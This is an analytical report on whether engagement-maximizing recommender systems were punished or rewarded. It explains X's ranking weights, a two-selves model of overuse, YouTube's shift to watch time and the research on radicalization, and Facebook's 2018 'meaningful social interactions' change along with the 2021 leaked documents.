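# Engagement-Maximizing Recommender Systems: Were They Punished or Rewarded?

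## How a feed that maximizes engagement works, and what punishment and reward would look like

A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user of a platform sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all run one. Since about 2012 the largest platforms have ranked items mainly by the engagement they expect each item to produce. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and coming back. Optimizing for engagement has led to scandals, advertiser boycotts, lawsuits and new laws in North America and Europe. The question is whether these consequences punished the platforms that optimized hardest, or whether those platforms were rewarded with so many users and so much revenue that rivals followed.

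It is not obvious whether engagement-maximizing feeds were punished or rewarded, because both can happen to one company at nearly the same time. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August 2026 to pay US states up to about $18 billion, and in October it reported quarterly revenue up 26%. Those two numbers don't show what Meta would have earned with a feed designed less to maximize engagement, or how much of the growth, if any, came from ranking. Companies also tend to be penalized years after the conduct, but they earn the revenue immediately.

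### How the feed works

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023, Knight First Amendment Institute) describes how social media feeds changed over two decades. Early feeds simply showed people posts from accounts they subscribed to. Later feeds showed posts that their contacts reshared, and feeds now increasingly show whatever an algorithm predicts people will engage with. TikTok's main feed comes closest to being purely algorithmic.

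X's feed is the easiest to describe because the company publishes much of its code. When a user opens the For You feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 in the version that Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a separate model finds the others, which come from strangers. According to documentation that X (2026) released in May, this model turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

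Next, a neural network estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions on every remaining post, such as liking it, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering or following the author. Four of the fifteen are negative: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The network bases its estimates on past behaviour. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. The predictions are useful in aggregate, over billions of them, but individually they are still poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

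The software then has to turn fifteen probabilities into one order. It computes a ranking score for each post:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

The company chooses the weights. Li and Gao (2026) write in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that predicting what users will do is a forecasting task, but setting what each action is worth is a judgment that the platform can easily change. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to release its weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* A reply then counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights that X published in August 2026, the reply fell to 5 and the other two were unchanged.

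That one cut is enough to reorder a feed. Take two posts with invented probabilities, and ignore all actions but these three.

| | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.335 | 0.250 |
| Political jibe | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.455 | 0.200 |

At the old reply weight, the jibe ranks first because its extra replies count for more than all the photograph's likes. The photograph ranks first once the weight drops below 7.5, as it does with the new weight. The user's tastes and the two posts stay the same.

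Negative weights can matter as much as positive ones. Social Media Today listed X's August 2026 values, which include 20 for copying a post's link and minus 234 for reporting the post. The second weight is multiplied by the probability of a report, so a one-in-a-thousand chance subtracts 0.234, which would lower the photograph's score from 0.250 to 0.016. A feed designed to maximize engagement can therefore still penalize some kinds of annoyance.

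Li and Gao object to adding up predicted actions, because many quick reactions can then make up for a lack of thoughtful ones. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it in simulation on tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the advantage of tweets linking to low-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. A threshold that withheld amplification until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did help. The simulation covered only one platform, but it suggests that how the score combines predictions matters as well as the weights.

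After scoring, the software reduces how often the same author appears and mixes in advertisements. Outsiders can trace only part of this process. Bekavac and Mayer audited an earlier release and counted 13 places where the running code depends on a model, list or setting that X did not publish.

### Testing and selling

Engineers usually do not know in advance which changes will raise engagement, so they test them on live users. In an A/B test, a random group gets the change, a control group does not, and the company compares the two. These tests can detect very small gains, which lets a platform accumulate many of them. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which concerns TikTok despite its name, describes a new source of candidates that raised engagement with one category of content by about 4.1%. The gain across the whole app was only 0.0111%, but it was still statistically significant.

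Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) held a workshop with practitioners from seven platforms. Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, explains that such a company maximizes different things at different levels. The ranking score maximizes predicted actions within a single feed. Launch decisions rest on experiments of a week or two. Teams are judged on results over six to twelve months, compared with a group of users who never received the new features. The company as a whole tracks daily users and revenue. A feed can therefore push hard for clicks while executives worry about people leaving.

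A/B tests detect some reasons for leaving better than others. If users find a feed dull, or feel bad after two hours of it, fewer of them open the app the next day, and the test measures the drop. If they decide after six months that the app does nothing for them, the company has made so many changes by then that it can't tell which one made them leave. Long tests are rare but can be informative. Narayanan reports that Facebook found more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A/B tests can't detect the effect of people quitting because they think a platform damages democracy, since that harm reaches the treatment and control groups alike.

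Advertising pays for these feeds. In another essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these indicate attention they can sell. Longer sessions also leave more room for advertisements. Relying on this revenue gives advertisers some leverage over the companies, since few brands want to appear beside a post that holds attention by being vile. X's code includes a component that tracks this risk when placing advertisements.

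### Why people watch what they would not choose

Maximizing engagement is troubling mainly because engagement only sometimes measures what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that the guests have finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it, even though some of them hoped the host would take the bowl away.

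Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets value v, on average, from each item as long as it is interested. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After every item the reflective self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self only reacts: with probability p an item appeals to it, and then the user goes on to the next item whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Two formulas follow:

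items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the period when the reflective self is interested. The second covers the overrun, when the user gains nothing from the items and still loses W on each. Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Expected items viewed | Net value to the user |
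|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises while the user's benefit falls, and then the user quits altogether. The platform sees only the middle column. It could also have reached 14 items with p at zero, by offering content that held the reflective self's interest for longer, and the net value would then have been 7 instead of 1. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to distinguish them. The platform in this model wants to make users happy but goes wrong by treating behaviour as preference.

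The risk that users will quit only weakly limits how hard a platform optimizes for engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when the platform varies only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. A platform that stops just short of the point where users quit keeps its audience and nearly all of that engagement. Users also quit at that point only if their reflective self correctly predicts how much they will overuse the platform. Those who underestimate it would keep coming back even though it left them worse off. The model also leaves out habit, the way past use can change what a person enjoys later.

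Evidence suggests that the gap also exists outside the model. In a 2018 passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." The best recent evidence comes from X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, then compared posts from accounts they followed with those in the For You feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values. People engage with what they disagree with, and the software counts that engagement as interest. In an earlier experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users built feeds around values they chose themselves, and the order of posts had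 no correlation with the order in their engagement feeds.

Stated values are an imperfect measure of what people want, because people may describe the reader they would like to be, and a post can conflict with their values without their regretting having seen it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for them, but also that ranking by stated preference might strengthen echo chambers. Still, the evidence is good enough to reject the simple defence that people must want what a feed shows them because they keep looking at it.

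### What would count as punishment

The two-selves model predicts that a platform that maximizes engagement will be punished by losing users. A loss counts as punishment if people quit or permanently cut their time because of the feed. If they switched to a newer app that optimizes harder for engagement, that would suggest that maximizing engagement is rewarded.

Losing advertisers counts as punishment when total ad spending on the platform drops and stays down. Even a widely reported boycott may not cause a lasting drop if smaller advertisers buy the vacant ad space.

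A fine should be compared with what the company earned from the conduct. If the fine is smaller, however large it looks, the company still profited and the fine was effectively a business expense. It can still deter if managers expect the next fine to be bigger.

Forced redesign is a different kind of punishment because it changes the ranking and the interface directly. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) note that Meta maintained for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced almost every state attorney general. How much a redesign hurts the company depends on how much it reduces engagement. If time spent on the apps and revenue don't fall, the company has lost very little and its warning was wrong.

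Some pressure on platforms never leads to a formal penalty. Cunningham and colleagues list pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the media among the reasons platforms give weight to quality in their rankings. A company that optimizes its feed less aggressively for engagement because it fears a scandal bears a loss that won't appear in court records.

### What would count as reward

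More time on the app is the weakest sign of reward, because it is close to what the system maximizes. A growing share of the time people spend across competing apps is better evidence. Revenue growth is stronger evidence still if it outpaces the online advertising market and does not come from something else, such as more precise targeting.

Imitation by rivals may be the strongest sign of reward. Rivals have their own data and money at stake, so when they rebuild their products to resemble the one that optimizes hardest for engagement, they are betting that it will be profitable. But they can be wrong. Narayanan mentions that when Instagram moved towards algorithmic recommendations, its users protested loudly enough to make it reverse some of the changes.

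### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that when a platform optimizes hard for engagement, users tire of the feed, advertisers grow nervous and legislators act, and together they cancel the gains. Creators can speed this up by producing clickbait. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, show in a model that ranking by engagement rewards clickbait as well as quality, and suggest that it may fail to keep users over the long run in a competitive market. If the hypothesis is right, the platforms that optimized hardest should see their gains fade and, without a court order, start reducing the weight they give engagement.

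The rival hypothesis is that optimizing hard for engagement reinforces itself. A company can see the gain within two weeks in an experiment, while the backlash takes years, is hard to trace to any one decision, and falls partly on people who never use the app. A company that forgoes the gain loses audience to one that takes it. Narayanan observed in 2023 that TikTok's success was pushing other platforms to make algorithms more central to their products. If this hypothesis is right, companies should keep copying the approach even as the penalties grow, and those that have paid penalties should keep gaining market share.

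A platform can be rewarded for maximizing engagement over one period and punished for it over another, and a law can make the two harder to tell apart. A rule that binds every platform at once might lower engagement across the industry but still leave the company that optimized hardest ahead of its rivals, with no reason to regret having done it first.

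## YouTube's switch to watch time

YouTube, which Google owns, is a long test of the two hypotheses because it chose a new engagement target in 2012 and has revised it ever since. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over its search and recommendations in early 2011, the software ranked videos by clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives Goodrow's example of the problem. Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and get a video of a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try several more videos, and each one added to the view count even if it wasn't what the viewer wanted.

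On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time, the minutes a user spends watching, the main basis for its recommendations. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old method to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. That October, YouTube extended the change to search results. It told creators that it favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, so making a video longer or shorter would not necessarily help.

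Views fell by about 20% in a day. Creators called to say something had broken, and one, who had quit a job to make misleading videos, was afraid of missing mortgage payments. Goodrow said that just as many people kept visiting and watch time rose. Accounts of those first months conflict. YouTube wrote that total viewing time went up immediately, while Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had dropped along with views, even as minutes per video climbed from 3.39 in January to 3.95. YouTube had better data but also a stronger motive to call the change a success. The growth over the next few years is less in doubt, since Business Insider reported that watch time rose 50% a year.

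YouTube argued that people who watch more must be happier with what they find. Ranking videos by watch time does discourage deceptive thumbnails, because viewers who feel cheated leave, but it doesn't address the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, where people keep watching after they have stopped benefiting.

### A billion hours a day

In the fall of 2012, YouTube's leaders set a target of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Efrati, in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, attributes the target to Salar Kamangar, then chief executive, and his lieutenants, and says it equaled about 20% of the time people spent watching television. The target was closer to a seven- or eightfold increase than the tenfold increase the accounts describe, since YouTube's own figure for 2012 was over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day.

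By 2014 YouTube was a third of the way to its goal, according to MediaPost. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive that year, recalled that some people thought the goal "would break the internet" but liked having such a clear number. YouTube reached the goal in 2016, and Goodrow announced this the following February in *You know what's cool?*. Smartphones and faster mobile networks spread in the same years, so ranking doesn't explain all of the growth.

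### How the 2016 system ranked videos

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described the software behind the later part of that climb. Like X's, it works in two stages. The first, candidate generation, cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred. As on X, a neural network matches videos to users, based on their viewing history, searches and details such as location. The engineers trained this network on videos that people had finished, because few users press the like button.

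A second network ranks the candidates. It uses hundreds of facts about the user and the video, such as how much of this channel the user has already watched and how often the user has ignored this same recommendation. For each candidate it estimates the watch time that one showing will produce. The method is a modified logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event such as a click. Normally every click counts once in training. Here each click counts in proportion to the time watched, and each ignored showing counts once. If the site shows a video N times and gets k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the model learns

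odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

Most showings get no click, so N − k is close to N and the odds are close to the average watch time per showing.

Suppose the site shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a misleading thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, with viewers watching for half a minute each. The other is a lecture that gets 30 clicks, with viewers watching for eight minutes each. Ranking by clicks puts the first video ahead by more than three to one. The formula divides total minutes watched by the number of times the video was shown but not clicked, so the first video scores 50/900, or 0.06, and the lecture scores 240/970, or 0.25. This is an improvement, but the formula doesn't account for a video's content or how viewers feel about it afterwards, so a conspiracy theory video with the same clicks and watch time would score as high as the lecture.

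### The charge of radicalization

In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known charge against this system, writing that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century" (quoted in Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*). She argued that more extreme videos hold attention better, so software that maximizes watch time will keep recommending increasingly extreme ones. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of viewing, so even a slight bias toward such videos would matter.

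Researchers call this escalation a rabbit hole and distinguish it from a filter bubble, in which a user mostly gets videos that fit opinions they already hold. Researchers have found decent evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube but have had much more difficulty finding rabbit holes.

Early research tended to support the charge. *Systematic review*, a survey of work on YouTube and problematic content, counted seven studies of pathways to extremist videos, six of which implicated the recommender. But much of this work followed links between videos without a real user's history, or followed users without data on what YouTube had recommended to them. In the most influential example, Ribeiro and colleagues traced nearly 6 million commenters across 349 channels and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels often moved on to "alt-right" ones. This pattern is worrying, but it could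 have arisen with or without the recommender's influence.

Chen and colleagues recorded both what people watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them, using a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed in the second half of 2020. Among participants who did not already subscribe to "alternative" or extremist channels, only 3% followed a recommendation to one. Viewers of these channels were mostly people with high levels of racial and gender resentment, who often subscribed or arrived from links on other sites.

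*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, to separate the recommender's influence from the user's. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the person's actual next 60, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing, and the gap was widest for the most partisan people. When an account switched from far-right to moderate news, far-right videos nearly disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos, but they stayed on the homepage longer. The design treats a person's later choices as their own preference, although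 years of earlier recommendations may have helped form it.

The largest audit, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), is less reassuring. The researchers trained 100,000 automated accounts on political videos, then had them follow the "up next" suggestions. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average video moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the leftmost accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the rightmost. These shifts were small, but conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic channels took a growing share of the recommendations. That share never passed 2.5%, yet over 32% of accounts met at least one such channel. Small shares can reach many accounts because a 2.5% chance at each of 20 independent steps gives about a 40% chance of at least one encounter.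 These accounts had watched only political videos from one side, which few people do.

The evidence above is about what people see, but critics charged that recommendations also change what people believe. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a copy of YouTube and four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, some participants got recommendations that mostly agreed with the last video they had watched, and others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their opinions about gun control or the minimum wage. A fourth experiment, with sequences of increasingly extreme videos, did not produce the feared effect either. However, sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, while the theory is about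 months of viewing.

In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) compared a year of viewing, from 2021 to 2022, by 52 Americans who had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action for a cause and 286 who had not. The first group's videos contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. But the group's exposure to both fell during the year, whereas a rabbit hole would have increased it. Most of the channels the group favoured were news channels, including CNN and Fox. The data don't show which videos YouTube had recommended, so the study leaves open whether its recommendations radicalise viewers.

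For *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues ran about 12,000 automated sessions with no viewing history in YouTube's news section in France during the 2022 presidential campaign. Far-left and far-right politicians received nearly all the recommendations that went to political figures. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper counts more recommendations for far-left figures than for the whole category of YouTube creators that includes them. The researchers also did not measure how many videos each camp had uploaded, and a party that is very active on YouTube will appear often in recommendations. The imbalance was already present at the first step and grew little afterwards, which suggests that recommendations were skewed from the start rather than becoming steadily more extreme.

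This evidence weighs against the claim that YouTube radicalizes its users en masse, at least since 2019. Nobody outside the company recorded what recommendations a representative group of real people received while it was pursuing its billion-hour goal, and that gap is unlikely to be filled now. As Chen and colleagues point out, the most susceptible people may already have been radicalized by the time researchers began studying the question.

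### Demoting "borderline" videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos with harmful misinformation, such as miracle cures and flat-earth claims. It said this would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site. Users could still find these videos by searching, and a channel's subscribers could still get them as recommendations. Outside evaluators give up to nine opinions on each sample video, and YouTube trains software to apply their judgments to the rest.

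In June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that watch time from recommendations of borderline videos had fallen by over 50% in the United States. In December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% fall. The 70% figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, and covers only recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel. It leaves out subscriptions and outside links, the routes that Chen and colleagues found most important. YouTube also decided what counted as borderline. Still, outside researchers running simulations found that problematic recommendations became rarer over the same period, so the decline is probably real.

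YouTube had meanwhile been changing what its recommender optimized for. In a 2021 post, it described a measure called "valued watchtime." The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as valued only if they give four or five. Because most people never fill in a survey, a model predicts their answers, and engineers test it on real answers withheld from its training. Valued watchtime is a non-engagement signal, and it addresses a problem that watch time did not, which is that people can spend time on videos they don't value. Goodrow, who wrote the post, admitted to staying up late watching random videos when there were better things to watch.

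### Backlash or a better measure

These changes are evidence that YouTube was punished for maximizing engagement only where pressure forced them. Changes that simply made people stay longer continued the same strategy with a better metric.

The switch from clicks to watch time clearly belongs to the second kind, because no scandal forced it and the company accepted a lower view count for a measure that tracked lasting use more closely. The surveys probably started as the second kind too, since YouTube introduced them before the 2019 demotions, in response to complaints about clickbait. YouTube also says that demoting salacious and tabloid videos made watch time 0.5% higher over two and a half months than it would have been without limits.

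The borderline demotions look much more like a response to backlash. They came after advertisers had withdrawn in 2017, and Fortune (2019) interpreted the January announcement as a response to a BuzzFeed News investigation into conspiracy videos. In April, Fortune (2019) reported that a planned "quality watch time" measure was meant to please advertisers and ward off criticism that YouTube was addictive and socially corrosive. Better measurement of satisfaction can't explain the demotions either, because Goodrow wrote that YouTube doesn't want to recommend a flat-earth video even if the viewer may be very satisfied with it. The reasons in his post included distrust among advertisers, the press and policy makers, and lost sales, since many advertisers refuse to appear beside such videos.

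Pressure did change YouTube's ranking, which may partly explain why audits after 2019 had less alarming findings. But the demoted content earned little and made up only a fraction of 1% of American viewing. Although YouTube has not published how the demotions affected total watch time, they can't have reduced it much.

YouTube's advertising revenue still rose from $11.2 billion in 2018 to $15.1 billion in 2019, the year of the demotions, according to Google's parent company, Alphabet. For 2025, Alphabet reported more than $60 billion in combined revenue from YouTube's advertising and subscriptions. YouTube accounted for 12.5% of all US viewing on television sets in May 2025, compared with 7.5% for Netflix, according to Nielsen. These figures exclude viewing on phones and computers.

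## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the 2021 leak

In January 2018, while YouTube was refining its measure of watch time, Facebook announced that it would put less emphasis on time spent. Its News Feed, the personalized stream of posts where users spent most of their time on the site, would favour exchanges with friends and family over videos and articles from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

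Internal documents that leaked in 2021 describe a business motive for the change, so Facebook may not have been simply giving up engagement for the sake of users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported that comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never established why activity was falling, though they suspected that professional video was part of the problem. In a training video, one employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

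Public figures from that winter fit this account. DW reported that the number of daily users in the United States and Canada had fallen for the first time. Facebook (2018) announced that showing fewer viral videos and making similar changes had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. The company gave up some viewing in the hope of getting more commenting and posting, which it thought would keep people coming back. The change was therefore more like YouTube's swap of clicks for watch time than Zuckerberg's announcement suggested.

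### How the points worked

Facebook built the new measure in just over a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who gave the feedback than what form it took. Facebook also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of response. The weights therefore partly reflected how well a response kept people posting, which could differ from how much it meant to them. For example, many users put little value on having their posts reshared, yet even a reshare with no added text counted five times as much as a like.

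A like earned one point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" earned five, as did a plain reshare. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment qualified if it had at least five different words. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

The table applies these weights to two hypothetical posts, each with 150 responses in total. The multiplier for friends is assumed to be 1.

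| | Points each | Friend announces a new job | Stranger attacks a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 125 | 40 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 15 ("love") | 40 ("angry") |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 6 | 50 |
| Points before multiplier | | 400 | 1,840 |
| Multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Final points | | 400 | 552 |

The attack wins even though it loses 70% of its points for coming from a stranger. Its comments account for 1,500 of the original 1,840 points, and an insult of five words earns as much as five words of congratulation. Counting the angry reactions as zero would lower the attack's final score to 492, which still beats the job announcement. (As on X, the feed itself used predictions of these actions.)

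### What Facebook's researchers found

Canal Meio quotes an employee who asked in late 2017, before the change launched, whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with controversial posts.

In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that the quality of their feeds had dropped. That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive content. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled to get any attention. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data supported his complaint.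 In November a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when they had more negative comments. Shocking news might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking, but the correlation still gave publishers a reason to provoke people.

Political parties described the same incentive. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these got the most engagement and "you use what works." Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

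Parties that campaign negatively have a reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the increase even if Facebook's ranking change had no effect. The parties' accounts are better evidence about their own decisions. Several parties in different countries told Facebook that they had changed what they posted because the ranking had changed.

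Other researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality political news. They also describe a flaw in how Facebook demoted harmful posts. When the software flagged a post as possibly harmful, it could halve the post's ranking score. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit. A few posts reached a billion, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

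### Fixes adopted and refused

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Researchers later focused on a component called downstream MSI, which raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore appear near the top of a user's feed partly because of how other people were likely to react to it. In early tests, weakening this component for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

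Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, wanted to extend the change to other subjects. She briefed Zuckerberg in April 2020 and wrote afterwards that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Hagey and Horwitz report no estimate of how much the fix would have reduced engagement. Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for users' well-being, but two years later a fix meant to improve what users saw could launch only if it didn't materially lower MSI.

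Facebook made exceptions for a few dangerous places, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In a leaked planning document, Facebook staff proposed covering all content in "at-risk" countries because the software for recognizing political posts missed too many there. They planned to track the effect on misinformation, but also on MSI and the number of visits.

The argument over the angry emoji lasted longer. Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction from five points to four in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed giving fewer points to the reactions most common on toxic posts, such as "angry", while keeping "love" and "sad" at four. Managers stopped the worldwide rollout at the last minute because they did not want to value some emotions more than others. Treating all reactions alike also caused problems. One employee pointed out that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

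In 2020 Facebook cut each reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Public relations played a part, since staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend. Company data scientists then found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one document, users' activity on Facebook did not change.

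Facebook had therefore spent more than a year putting off a fix that did it no measurable harm. Stepanov's proposal might not have been as harmless. "Angry" was the least used reaction, so removing it was always likely to do little harm, whereas downstream MSI affected how posts spread from one person to the next.

### Haugen's disclosures and Facebook's reply

Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, leaked the documents. She shared more than 1,300 of them, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues). The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. In October, Haugen revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes* and accused the company of choosing its own interests whenever they conflicted with the public good (Bauder and Liedtke, 2021, *Whistleblower says Facebook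 routinely chose ‘profit over safety’*). She testified to the US Senate two days later and to the British Parliament later that month.

Haugen also filed eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what American companies tell investors. Each one accused Facebook of misleading investors about some part of its business, according to Just Security. Gizmodo Australia reports that in the complaint about the 2018 change, Haugen's lawyers wrote that Zuckerberg had misled investors by announcing that Facebook would emphasize meaningful interactions over engagement, and cited an internal document that said the new approach had made misinformation and hate speech worse.

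Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, answered the Journal's first stories in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He accused the paper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" to make complicated questions look simple. He also argued that some of the fixes researchers suggest have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so turning one down doesn't mean ignoring the research. That is fair in general, but with downstream MSI, the drawback that worried Zuckerberg was lost engagement. Clegg discussed vaccines and well-being in some detail but hardly touched on ranking.

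The complaint about selective reading is stronger for the angry emoji. Reason (2021) objected that "love" had carried the same extra weight and that people used it about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry"). Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the Washington Post's headline as misleading. Facebook had not set out to promote anger in particular, and the arithmetic partly supports the critics. People also clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, so at the original weights "angry" would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons.

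But a site-wide total is a poor guide to any one post. Angry reactions were concentrated on political and health misinformation, where they could make up much of a post's score. Comments had a far heavier weight, which rewarded arguments whichever emoji people chose. Facebook also confirmed to Merrill and Oremus that the weight of "angry" was now zero. A spokeswoman told Metz, however, that MSI was no "sea change", since the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

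Haugen decided which documents to copy, and reporters decided which to quote. Cameron and colleagues have since published many of these documents, including 37 about ranking released in May 2022, so outsiders can check the quotations against their context. They still can't tell whether the documents Haugen didn't copy would make the company look better.

### What changed afterwards

The hearings embarrassed Facebook, and at the end of October 2021 the parent company renamed itself Meta. It said the new name reflected its plans for virtual worlds. The timing led people to suspect that the scandal contributed to the change, but the documents about ranking don't show whether it did.

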